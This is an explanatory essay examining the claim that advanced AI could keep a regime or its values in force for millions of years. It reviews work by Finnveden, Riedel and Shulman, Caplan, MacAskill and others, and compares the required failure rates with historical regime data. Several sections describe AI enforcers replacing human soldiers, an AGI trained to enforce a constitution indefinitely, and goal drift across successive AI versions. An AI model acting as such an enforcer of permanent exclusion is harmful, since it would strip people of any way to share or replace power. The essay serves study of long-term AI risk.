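# The argument that AI could make a regime stable for millions of years

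## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Some researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence argue that advanced AI would let a regime keep power, or keep its goals in force, for a million years or more. A regime here means the people, rules and goals that control a state or the whole world, not the land and population they control. No regime has come close to lasting that long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea only since the 1940s. Proponents reply that regimes have fallen for a fairly small number of reasons, such as rulers dying and armies deserting, and that AI could remove all of them. The argument interests people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), because an oppressive regime that never ended could be as great a loss as extinction.

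The strongest published version of the argument is *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). (The paper first came out in October 2022, but the current web version is dated a year later.) They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, they make three claims.

1. Detailed and subtle goals can survive far into the future with no loss of information.
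2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AGI systems that would very probably serve those goals, ably and faithfully, until some outside force stopped them or the goals themselves called for a halt.
3. Suppose most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to found such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. It could then carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

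The third assertion starts from a large assumption, an agreement among the powers, so it leaves open how a dictator or a company would come to command the world. It also leaves open which goals the resulting institution would serve. The authors' examples are democratic decision-making, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and the wishes of some chosen group of humans. An eternal tyranny is one of many possible cases, and they think humane values might also need this kind of stability to survive.

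They call a feature of the world "locked in" at some moment if people could not have foreseen its long-run shape before then, but far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. By this definition, human extinction and the permanent victory of one set of values are both lock-in events, though other writers define lock-in differently. They say an AI system has a "goal" if it reliably picks actions that are good at bringing about a certain result, and makes mistakes only by accident, never as sabotage.

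### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Much of this literature is about totalitarian regimes. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare distinguishes these regimes by the complete and enforced subservience of everyone to the state. The historian Richard Pipes gave a standard list of their features: an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan uses this list in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and traces every feature to one aim, remaking human nature. Merely authoritarian governments control less of life, and Caplan grants that they have been quite durable. "Stable totalitarianism" means a totalitarian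 regime that lasts many millennia or forever.

Clare sorts the causes of past collapses into external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem, which is the risk that a regime changes or breaks up when power passes from one leader to the next. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany in 1945, but Caplan argues that this defeat was not inevitable. He says that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, that Hitler's own generals wanted a less aggressive policy, and that Hitler would probably have stayed dictator for life if he had been less eager for war.

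The obvious example of internal resistance is 1989, when crowds filled the streets of Eastern Europe and one communist government after another fell. But a change of leader in Moscow had opened the way for that resistance. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, and in Caplan's account the satellite states collapsed because Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed. Caplan also warns that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one observation, which leaves very few to reason from.

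China is the clearest example of how succession can change a regime. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping took over following a brief struggle, in effect privatised farming and played down Maoist ideology. China remained a dictatorship but was no longer totalitarian. Caplan attributes communist reform to new leaders who would no longer sacrifice lives and wealth for the system. He rejects the more comforting explanation that the system had proved unworkable, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

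Finnveden and colleagues classify the historical causes slightly differently. They add a fourth cause to Clare's three, which is new technology that favours new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. They also distinguish two kinds of rebellion. In the first, which includes some coups, the state's essential supporters, such as its soldiers, turn on it or stand aside. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters fight them. Replacing soldiers with loyal machines would deal with disloyal soldiers, but a regime that fears its whole population also needs to be much stronger than that population.

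### How the argument developed

George Orwell set out the basic structure of the argument in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In a passage that Caplan quotes, Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, misrule bad enough to rouse the masses, the growth of a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of the will to govern. Orwell wrote that a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently. Later versions mostly follow the same structure, listing what brings regimes down and identifying which of those causes technology could remove.

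In a 2005 preview of his chapter on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asked whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was inherent or accidental. He answered that they could have lasted much longer, but that succession was an obstacle because future leaders who see richer and freer countries lose faith in the system. A regime can shut them in, but the country then stagnates until its neighbours can overwhelm it. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries for its leaders to see or for it to fall behind.

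Caplan worried about brain scans to expose secret sceptics within the party, genetic screening, drugs that induce docility, and life extension for the leader. He doubted that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer, since the old methods of policing had been enough while the leaders stayed committed. He mentioned AI only in a footnote, where he responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might allow one country to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to do this.

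Ten years later, AI had moved from the footnote to the centre of the argument. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He named the means as lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and pervasive sensors and digital footprints. He also warned that democracies could slide into totalitarianism as power shifted from the public towards elites and especially leaders. In that passage he discusses how such regimes arise and consolidate, but doesn't say how many years they could last.

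The claim about duration came from people thinking about the very long term. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) classed an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. According to a reference page on the EA Forum, Ord's scheme distinguishes dystopias that most of the people living in them want, that only some want, and that nobody wants. Orwell's world is the second kind, which a few people enforce on the rest. This classification shows why a permanent dystopia would matter but gives little detail about how a regime could become permanent.

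The physicist Jess Riedel worked on the mechanism in *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which mainly claims that an AGI with stable goals could feasibly fix those goals in place permanently. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on Riedel's notes for his essays on why this might be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and listed what had stopped past emperors from keeping their societies unchanged: ageing and death, the turnover of generations, the limits of any government's control, natural events, and the wish of many governments to improve things. He thought advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these. Competition between societies seemed to him harder to remove, because governments with perfect control at home could still attack one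 another.

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote with two others, followed in 2022. It focused on a lasting institution instead of an immortal dictator, extended the claim to almost any set of values, and examined the possible causes of failure one at a time. Earlier that year, the philosopher William MacAskill had written about rulers' motives in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He collected cases of rulers who tried to stamp out rival beliefs or postpone their own deaths. Kim Il-Sung, for example, spent public money on longevity research.

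Clare's 2024 profile combined the parts of the argument for general readers and divided the path into three steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. Clare also described a smaller version, in which the regime of one large country entrenches its rule over its own people indefinitely, perhaps with technology that it bought or stole. This would not require conquering the world, though it also would not decide the whole world's fate.

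In August 2025 MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, with the most concrete account so far of how a regime could do this. He imagines a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to treat enforcing it as a goal. It then either gives that AGI control of the state or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned, in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working systems have strayed. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. In another case, Stalin can copy his own mind, and every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is Stalin. In a third, the rulers design the population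 itself to approve of them. Such a dictatorship would not need surveillance or terror, so it would not have to be totalitarian.

MacAskill also named a way around the objection that nobody could build a million-year regime in one go. In "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Finnveden and colleagues had made the same observation earlier without naming it. If each term is double the one before, seventeen terms cover more than 1.3 million years. But a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each term would have only about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen, so the odds must improve as the terms lengthen.

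### The argument in eight premises

Put together, these writings amount to the following argument. No single author sets it out in quite this form.

1. A regime can store its goals, in full detail and without error, for as long as it needs them.
2. AI systems will keep pursuing the stored goals, even as they learn new things and the world changes.
3. AI enforcers, meaning AI systems that do the policing, soldiering and administration for which a ruler now needs people, can replace the human supporters who might desert.
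4. Succession ends. Either the ruler does not die, or an AI system goes on ruling with the same goals.
5. The regime can hold off every rival, foreign or domestic.
6. The regime can survive natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions.
7. Technological change does not upset the regime, either because it controls the change or because the world reaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nothing major is left to invent.
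8. Someone able to do all this chooses to do it.

If AI systems do keep their goals (premise 2), much of premises 3 and 4 follows, because a machine whose goals never change does not defect or need a successor. If they do not, a regime that replaces its human officials with machines still has unreliable officials. Finnveden and colleagues regard the claims about storing information and defending against disruption as solid, and are somewhat less certain that AI systems can be given the intended goals and made to keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

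The three authors defend premise 5 only for what they call a dominant institution, a body with uncontested military and economic power that acts to keep that power. They think only an alien civilisation could pose a serious outside challenge to such an institution. They are more confident that a regime could last millions of years than billions. A regime that stayed on Earth for millions of years could halt all progress and avoid most occasions for change. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and it might then meet another civilisation.

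### Feasible and likely

Premises 1 to 7 are about what someone could do, whereas premise 8 is about what someone will do. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly leaves premise 8 aside, describing its claims as being about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". Something feasible can still be unlikely. For example, engineers could probably build a city of a million people in Antarctica, but nobody expects that to happen.

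They count technology as feasible only if well-resourced actors could reasonably be expected to develop it if those actors wanted stability, which is a much narrower standard than whatever the laws of physics allow. An institution counts as very stable only if an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours would give it a very high chance of lasting a very long time. They therefore claim that such an institution would probably last once built, but not that anyone is likely to build one. They allow that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals its own founders could never revise.

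One argument gives some reason to think that lasting stability is likely as well as feasible. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and no way out afterwards, it will almost certainly end up in one. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability of still being outside after 5,000 years is below 1%. Karnofsky similarly argues that open societies keep getting new chances to lock themselves in, while a locked-in society may need only a few years to make its condition permanent. However, the yearly chance may not stay fixed, since people who saw the danger might drive it towards zero. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a world where lock-in had become permanently improbable would already have stabilised something about itself. That is a fair reply, but a lasting constitutional bar on dictators would satisfy it as well as a lasting dictatorship would, so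 the argument supports stability of some kind, not tyranny in particular.

The writers who say how likely this is are judging different events. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts, but he counts both a seizure of power and the first division of star systems among settlers as such events. Clare considers only stable totalitarianism, puts its chance below 1% over roughly the next century, and thinks the chance is low partly because the rest of the world would fight to prevent such a regime.

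## What would count as the same regime after a million years?

A million years is about two hundred times as long as recorded history and more than three times as long as our species has existed. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, the first states, in Mesopotamia and Egypt, are about the same age, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. The Aztec empire, one of the examples in *AGI and Lock-in*, lasted about a century. At 25 years to a generation, a million-year regime would span some 40,000 generations, and the last of them might not belong to our species.

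Nearly everything about a country would change over a million years, so anyone who claims a regime could last that long has to say what must stay the same. There are at least four possibilities.

1. *The same ruler.* The person or machine now in charge is still in charge.
2. *The same rules.* Whoever rules got there by the procedure that applied at the start.
3. *The same goals.* Whoever rules is still trying to bring about what the founders wanted.
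4. *The same exclusion.* Everyone else still has no way to share power or to replace those who hold it.

### How Aristotle and political scientists answer

Aristotle came to the question through a dispute about debts. When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honour the old contracts, arguing that the tyrant had made them and the state had not. Whether that excuse works seems to depend on whether the state is still the same one. Aristotle, in *Politics*, first considers comparing a city to a river, which keeps its identity although the water is always flowing away. He prefers a comparison with a chorus. The same singers can form a tragic chorus and then a comic one, and we call these two different choruses. In his view a state is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so a new constitution makes a new state, while the inhabitants may be "the same or entirely different".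 By a constitution he means the arrangement of a state's offices, above all the highest. (He leaves open whether the new state should pay the old one's debts.)

This answer makes the rules decisive, and 40,000 generations of births and deaths are no obstacle to it. Modern political scientists who record when regimes begin and end take a similar view. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that identify the group from which leaders can come and determine who influences policy and the choice of leaders. They include informal rules, because many autocracies hide their real workings behind democratic forms. On their criteria, any of three events ends an autocratic regime:

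- someone other than the incumbent or an ally wins a competitive election and takes office;
- a coup, uprising, invasion or other use of force removes the government, and one with different rules replaces it;
- the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that leaders come from a different group, or a different group decides policy.

A leader's death does not by itself end a regime. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle, and the regime continued. The Iranian revolution of 1979 did end a regime, even though another autocracy followed, because clerics replaced the Shah's circle.

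Geddes and colleagues separately measure how long a leader stays in office, how long a regime lasts, and how long a country goes without democracy, which they call an autocratic spell. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so many autocratic spells lasted longer still.

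None of these measures tracks a regime's goals, which affects one of the main historical examples in the argument. Caplan treats Deng Xiaoping's reforms as the end of totalitarianism in China, and as evidence that succession is dangerous to such regimes. But China's leaders still came from the top of the Communist Party, and people outside it still had no way to remove them. The regime survived Mao's death if it is judged by its rules or by whom it excluded. Its goals, and the amount of control it exercised in pursuit of them, changed much more.

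Researchers who agree on a definition can still disagree about how much change ends a regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, define a regime in nearly the same way as Geddes and colleagues, as the rules essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. Yet for the country-years that the two datasets share, they count 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. They set a lower threshold for a substantial change of rules, and they count short transitional governments separately. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues divide it into three, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister with real power. A forecast that a regime will last a million years should therefore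 state how much change would end it.

The closest match to the fourth possibility, exclusion, is the definition of autocracy that Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke (2021) give in *Autocracy*. They define it as "politically exclusive rule", meaning that a single group monopolises the state and other groups have no routine way to share executive power or replace it. They deliberately leave out ideology and the extent of repression, so an autocracy could abandon its founding beliefs and become much less repressive but still be an autocracy. However, they wrote this definition to sort regimes into types, so it doesn't settle whether the same group must rule throughout or whether a series of different tyrants would count as the same regime.

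### What "lock-in" means

Writers on the very long term usually ask whether something is "locked in", and they disagree about what that means. Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's reference page *Value lock-in* (2022) similarly defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". These definitions are close to the everyday sense of the words, and they fit the phrase "a world in chains", which Ord used in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books.

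Finnveden and colleagues reject this kind of definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change and what their options are. For example, an AI that runs the world might have been built to dislike any amendment to its constitution. It could physically amend the constitution at any time, but it never will. Whether change is impossible depends on whether we treat the AI's dislike as limiting its options or as guiding its choice among them. MacAskill raises the same difficulty about people. Rulers who could change their minds and remake society, but won't, seem to him a central case that the term should cover.

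They therefore define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about the long run. They measure that uncertainty with a "pseudo-objective" probability, which is the forecast of the imaginary observer from the previous section. This observer knows far more than we do but still treats some things as random, such as the weather and the exact DNA of people not yet born. If they used your uncertainty or mine, reading a good history book could lock in the future. Strictly objective probability might not work either, since in a deterministic universe every outcome was certain from the beginning and nothing would ever *become* locked in.

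Imagining this observer lets us separate our ignorance from the institution's fragility. Suppose we can't tell whether a certain AI design will keep its goals. If it will, the observer would give the institution a 99% chance of lasting a million years, and if it won't, 1%. If we think the two cases equally likely, we should give the institution a 50% chance of lasting. We should also give 50% to a second institution whose survival depends on a future war that even the observer thinks could go either way. But the first institution has an even chance of being very stable, in the paper's sense, while the second has no chance of it. We could learn which case we are in by studying the AI further, but no amount of study today would let us predict who wins the war.

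The argument is mainly about "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. The lock-in counts as permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, or if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

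Global value lock-in and a lasting regime can each occur without the other. Two hostile empires with nearly the same values could fight for a million years, and one could conquer the other, while every powerful actor stayed within the permitted set of values. Conversely, a world dictator with an unbreakable hold on power has not produced value lock-in if he might still be persuaded to adopt a different religion.

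Most people would call it a disaster if a ruler rashly fixed his first guess about how people should live, but not if a society had reflected for centuries, was still open to argument, and just happened to be unlikely to change its mind. The paper acknowledges that its definition does not distinguish between these cases.

MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows, and applies it even to societies that keep changing. A society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, or a single event might set its direction. For example, whether the United States or China dominates the world after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could affect the value of the whole future, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. He concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary.

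He also thinks it matters much more whether values last than whether any individual or regime does, and he counts values as lasting even if they change in ways they themselves allow for. By this standard, even the American founders might turn out to have shaped the far future. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", and a victorious United States might one day build AI-enforced institutions on them.

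An institution can outlive its values. Replying to MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet often change their values greatly. Individual people change theirs within one lifetime. Hanson was disputing the inference from an immortal AI to immortal values, and he is right that it needs a separate argument, because whether AI systems would keep their goals depends on how they work and not just on how long they last.

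### A dead dictator's constitution

In a version of MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, a dictator writes a constitution, has engineers build an AI to enforce it, and dies. A million years and 40,000 generations later, the AI is still enforcing it. Has the regime lasted?

If the ruler has to be the same, the dictator's regime ended when he died. The AI may have ruled ever since, but it is not obvious what makes it one AI over that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save one AI system whose loyalty was beyond doubt and keep replacing its working AIs with fresh copies of that system. Each copy would be in use for only a limited time, but all of them would start with the same loyalties.

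If a regime stays the same as long as its rules do, Aristotle would say that the state has lasted, because its constitution has. Geddes and colleagues would first ask whether the group that supplies leaders changed when the dictator died. If he had always drawn his deputies from the army and the AI then pushed the generals aside, that group changed and a new regime began that day. If the AI was already his lawful heir and nothing else changed, the case looks more like the old Shah of Iran handing power to his son within the same regime.

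Sameness of goals is harder to judge. Suppose the constitution bars foreigners from public office. No foreign country has existed for 900,000 years, and half the population now consists of digital minds. Are they foreigners? The AI must decide, and the dictator never thought about it. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs that such a decision reflects goal drift, an unintended change in what the AI is trying to achieve, and not a proper response to new facts:

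- the decision plainly contradicts something the original goals stated clearly;
- an earlier, less informed version of the AI, given a short and honest summary, would be confident that the later one had broken a rule it never wanted broken;
- the decision depends on something that the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The last sign may point to a gap in the constitution rather than a fault in the AI. If two equally faithful copies reach opposite verdicts about digital minds, perhaps the dictator's wishes never settled the question. A regime can preserve only the goals its founder had, and over a million years more and more decisions might arise that those goals don't settle.

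The public is still excluded from power if the constitution gives them no say, but a constitution could give them one. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for an institution that prevents revolutions and still lets people change the system by voting. An AI that guarded free elections for a million years would preserve its founder's rules and goals without excluding the public from power.

### The same AI, rewritten ten thousand times

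If the AI is instead replaced once a century by a slightly revised version, which its predecessor has checked and approved, there will be 10,000 revisions in a million years. Each version approves the next, but that doesn't mean the first would approve the last. If every revision keeps 99.9% of what remains of the original goals, and nothing lost ever comes back, the share left at the end is 0.999^10,000, or about one part in 22,000.

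Someone who thinks gradual change preserves identity could say this is still the same ruler, much as a woman of eighty is the same person as the girl she once was. The rules have lasted, because the AI in power has always approved its successor. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell wrote that a ruling group remains one for as long as it can nominate its successors. Humans are still excluded too, since none had a part in any of the revisions. But the founder's goals have almost entirely gone. We could call the regime faithful to them only if he wanted them revised by this procedure, in which case MacAskill's point about recipes applies and the changes were part of the plan.

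The competing definitions of lock-in also give different results here. The human population finds the system almost impossible to change, but the AI has changed it 10,000 times, so Ord's wording gives no answer until someone specifies whose options count. Under the definition by uncertainty, the answer depends on whether the well-informed observer could have foreseen where the revisions would lead. If the revisions were always going to converge on one outcome, that outcome may have been locked in from the first century, even if the dictator wanted something very different. If their direction was random, the AI's values were never locked in, even though people were shut out of power for a million years.

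### Which meaning each version of the argument needs

In the story of the immortal dictator, a regime counts as the same if it has the same ruler. His survival alone guarantees little else, because he may change his mind. *AGI and Lock-in* requires the same goals, preserved in detail, which is much more demanding than survival in office. The paper relaxes this requirement a little. Founders might settle for an AI that mostly shares their values, and an AI that enforces a weapons ban need not judge every borderline case as its makers would have.

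Stable totalitarianism, which Caplan and Clare fear, requires the same exclusion as well as total control over people's lives, but the official ideology could change many times. Ord's category of existential catastrophe is looser still, because he writes of humanity "locked into a bad *set* of futures" (emphasis added). Terrible regimes could overthrow one another for ever, and humanity's potential would still be lost if no decent society ever followed. MacAskill's path-dependence is the least demanding and is hardly a claim about regimes, since it requires only that some early event have a lasting effect on how well things go.

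Of the four meanings, exclusion looks the easiest to satisfy. It requires only that whoever holds power wants to keep it and is able to, even if the founders' religion, economics and family line don't survive. People and machines with very different goals could share that wish. But exclusion needs an unbroken run of such rulers. Gorbachev came to power through the Soviet system's own procedures, then loosened the controls that had kept everyone else out.

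## How low must a regime's yearly risk of failure be?

Suppose a regime has the same probability, p, of falling in each year it is still standing. Its chance of surviving T years is then (1 − p)^T, which is very close to e^(−pT) when p is small, where e is about 2.718. Survival therefore depends only on the annual failure rate multiplied by the number of years. A 1% rate over a century and a one-in-a-million rate over a million years both make pT equal to 1, so both leave about a 37% chance of survival.

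If the yearly risk of failure is constant, it must be about 7 in 10 million for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years. A 90% chance requires a risk of about 1 in 10 million, and a 99% chance requires about 1 in 100 million. The average lifetime is 1 divided by the yearly risk, so a regime with a 99% chance of reaching a million years would last about 100 million years on average, which is longer than the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out.

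### Separate causes add up

A regime can fall to a coup, a conquest, an asteroid or a fault in its own machinery. If each collapse is counted under only one cause, the yearly rates of these causes add, and the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)T), where p₁, p₂, … are the rates. If a regime faces eight causes, each of which alone would leave it a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of lasting that long is (1/2)^8, or one in 256. For a 90% chance, each cause would have to produce a collapse no more than about once in 76 million years on average.

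Every cause of failure has to be this rare, because a single more common one would make the total risk too high. A regime that eliminated seven causes but still faced the eighth at one in 100,000 a year would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years.

A regime that removes one cause of failure can still fail from another. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of agrarian states, in which about 30% collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest simulated states have few rivals that could invade them, but they don't last correspondingly longer, because all of them eventually collapse from within. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a world government that had ended foreign conquest might also collapse from within.

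### What rates have real regimes had?

The median autocratic regime in the dataset that Geddes and colleagues compiled for 1946 to 2010 lasted 14 years, which at a constant rate means a roughly 5% chance of failing each year. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, but only about 2% of monarchies. Even at 2%, a monarchy would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century and 2 chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years. If we ignore changes from one autocracy to another and count only how long the public stayed excluded from power, the median rises only to 23 or 28 years, depending on whose definition of democracy we use.

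Rates also vary a great deal from year to year. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year between 1880 and the First World War, but that about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, a regime must keep its total chance of collapse over that period to 10%, and a single year with a 20% chance of collapse would exceed that limit.

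Empires have done better. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found a mean lifetime of 298 years among 168 empires from the last five thousand years, or a failure rate of about 0.34% a year. The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, as expected if the annual risk is constant, so an old empire was no safer than a young one. In 2011, Samuel Arbesman had found the same pattern among 41 ancient empires, with a mean lifetime of about 220 years. These averages depend on what counts as a single empire. The larger database treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

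In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied several hundred premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation, then levelled off, so some states persisted for millennia. But in an account of the work on the website Resilience, the researchers describe the risk as reaching a plateau "at a high level".

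The table compares these rates with what a million-year regime needs.

| | Failure rate per year | Times too high for an even chance | Times too high for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes, 1946–2010 | 13% | 190,000 | 13 million |
| Autocratic regimes, from their median lifetime | 5% | 71,000 | 4.9 million |
| Monarchies, 1946–2010 | 2% | 29,000 | 2 million |
| Arbesman's 41 ancient empires | 0.45% | 6,600 | 450,000 |
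| Ciliberti's 168 empires | 0.34% | 4,800 | 330,000 |

The gap is between nearly four and about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Proponents reply that all these regimes relied on mortal rulers and human soldiers, so their failures are weak evidence about a regime that relies on neither. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. He is right that past instability doesn't have to continue, but the table shows how much of it AI would have to remove. Suppose that succession, conquest, rebellion and the other familiar causes brought down 99% of empires, and that AI eliminated them all. The causes behind the other 1% would still end a regime after about 30,000 years on average.

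Nobody may have seen some of those remaining causes yet. The empires in Ciliberti's database existed for about 50,000 years in total. A cause that destroys an empire once in 100,000 years would more likely than not be missing from that record, but we should expect it to occur about ten times in a million years.

### Why no track record could show a low enough rate

Statisticians use a rule of thumb, the "rule of three", to limit how likely an event can be when it has not happened yet. A regime with a yearly failure rate p survives n years with probability e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a regime has lasted n years, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. After a thousand years, we could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3% a year, a limit barely better than the average empire's rate.

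Someone would have to watch a regime for more than 4 million years to establish that its yearly risk of failure is as low as 7 in 10 million. Watching many regimes at once helps, but not enough. The dataset of Geddes and colleagues covers 4,587 country-years, and even if no regime had fallen in any of them, the upper limit on the yearly risk would still be about 0.07%. Two hundred identical AI-run states would need more than 21,000 years to build up a long enough record, and that record would count only if the states failed independently of one another. Regimes did not fail independently in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe.

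The case for a million-year regime therefore has to use the method engineers use for failure rates too low to observe. They break the system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and calculate how often enough parts would fail together to bring down the whole system. Suppose a regime keeps copies of everything it needs at five sites. Each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the regime rebuilds whatever it has lost at the end of the year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. A few centuries of records from similar sites would support the 1% figure, so the estimate doesn't require 10 billion years of observation.

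The weak point is the assumption that the sites fail independently. If each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that a war, a software fault or a saboteur destroys all five sites together, the regime's yearly risk of failure is about one in 10,000, however many more sites it builds.

*AGI and Lock-in* reasons in much the same way. It goes through the known sources of instability and argues that a dominant institution could prevent or survive each of them. The institution would spread copies so widely that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. But the paper mostly argues that a danger would be very unlikely without estimating a rate, and it says that its list of past sources of instability isn't meant to be exhaustive. With a target of 1 in 10 million a year, sources missing from the list could add more risk than all the listed ones combined.

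Estimating the risk cause by cause has another difficulty. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study of ageing states, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on what is going on inside a society. If so, drought has no fixed failure rate, because the same drought may topple one state and hardly affect another. A well-prepared regime might survive shocks that ended past states, but a regime that was decaying unnoticed might fall to shocks it had survived before.

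### Lock-in escape velocity

The calculation so far assumes a constant failure rate, and at any constant rate above zero the regime eventually falls. If the rate changes over time, the chance of survival is e^(−R), where R is the sum of each year's risk of failure, p. (If the yearly risks are large, R must sum −ln(1 − p) instead of p.) If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, R stays finite over unlimited time, and the regime has a nonzero chance of lasting forever.

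MacAskill suggests that the rate could fall through "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each secure term to prepare one twice as long. If the first term is 10 years, they have to survive seventeen terms to pass a million years. A 95% chance of surviving each term gives them the 42% overall chance mentioned earlier, but 99% would give them about 84%, and 90% only about 17%.

This is much easier at first than a failure rate of 1 in 10 million a year, but it only postpones the need for such low rates. A 95% chance of surviving the first 10 years allows a failure rate of about 0.5% a year, and the average empire did better than that. The seventeenth term lasts 655,360 years, and a 95% chance of surviving it requires a rate of about 8 in 100 million a year. Doubling the length of each term gives the leaders time to work towards such a rate, but they may not be able to reach it.

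If the regime has a fixed 95% chance of surviving each term, its overall chance of survival also falls towards zero. That chance is about 25% after a billion years (27 terms) and 15% after a trillion (37 terms). To have a chance of lasting for ever, the regime must improve its odds from term to term. For example, if its risk of falling starts at 5% and halves with each term, it has about a 90% chance of never falling.

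*AGI and Lock-in* gives some reasons to expect the yearly risk to fall over time. A regime could learn from experience how to build more stable AI systems. Much of the work of making it stable, such as restructuring the government so that it can continually vet its essential AI systems, might need doing only once, after which reducing the risk by a few more orders of magnitude could take little effort. The paper acknowledges that other factors might make each further reduction harder. It also notes that the risk could be highest early on, because AI systems that think much faster than people might speed up wars and shifts of power as well as research. If history ran a hundred times faster, a regime with the ordinary durability of an empire would have more than a one-in-four chance of falling each year. Human rulers might then have to make society far more stable just to keep their power,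 or their lives, for a few decades.

There is little evidence that the yearly risk of failure kept falling as past regimes aged. Ciliberti found that empires became no safer with age, and Scheffer and colleagues found that young states became less safe as they aged. Individual rulers seem to have become no safer either. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that half of Chinese emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended within about 10 years, and that the chance of a reign ending stayed the same however long it had already lasted. *Cliophysics*, which applies engineers' reliability theory to African countries, reports that in many of them new polities fail often, and those that get through the early unrest fail less. But the failure rate later rises again as the government loses legitimacy.

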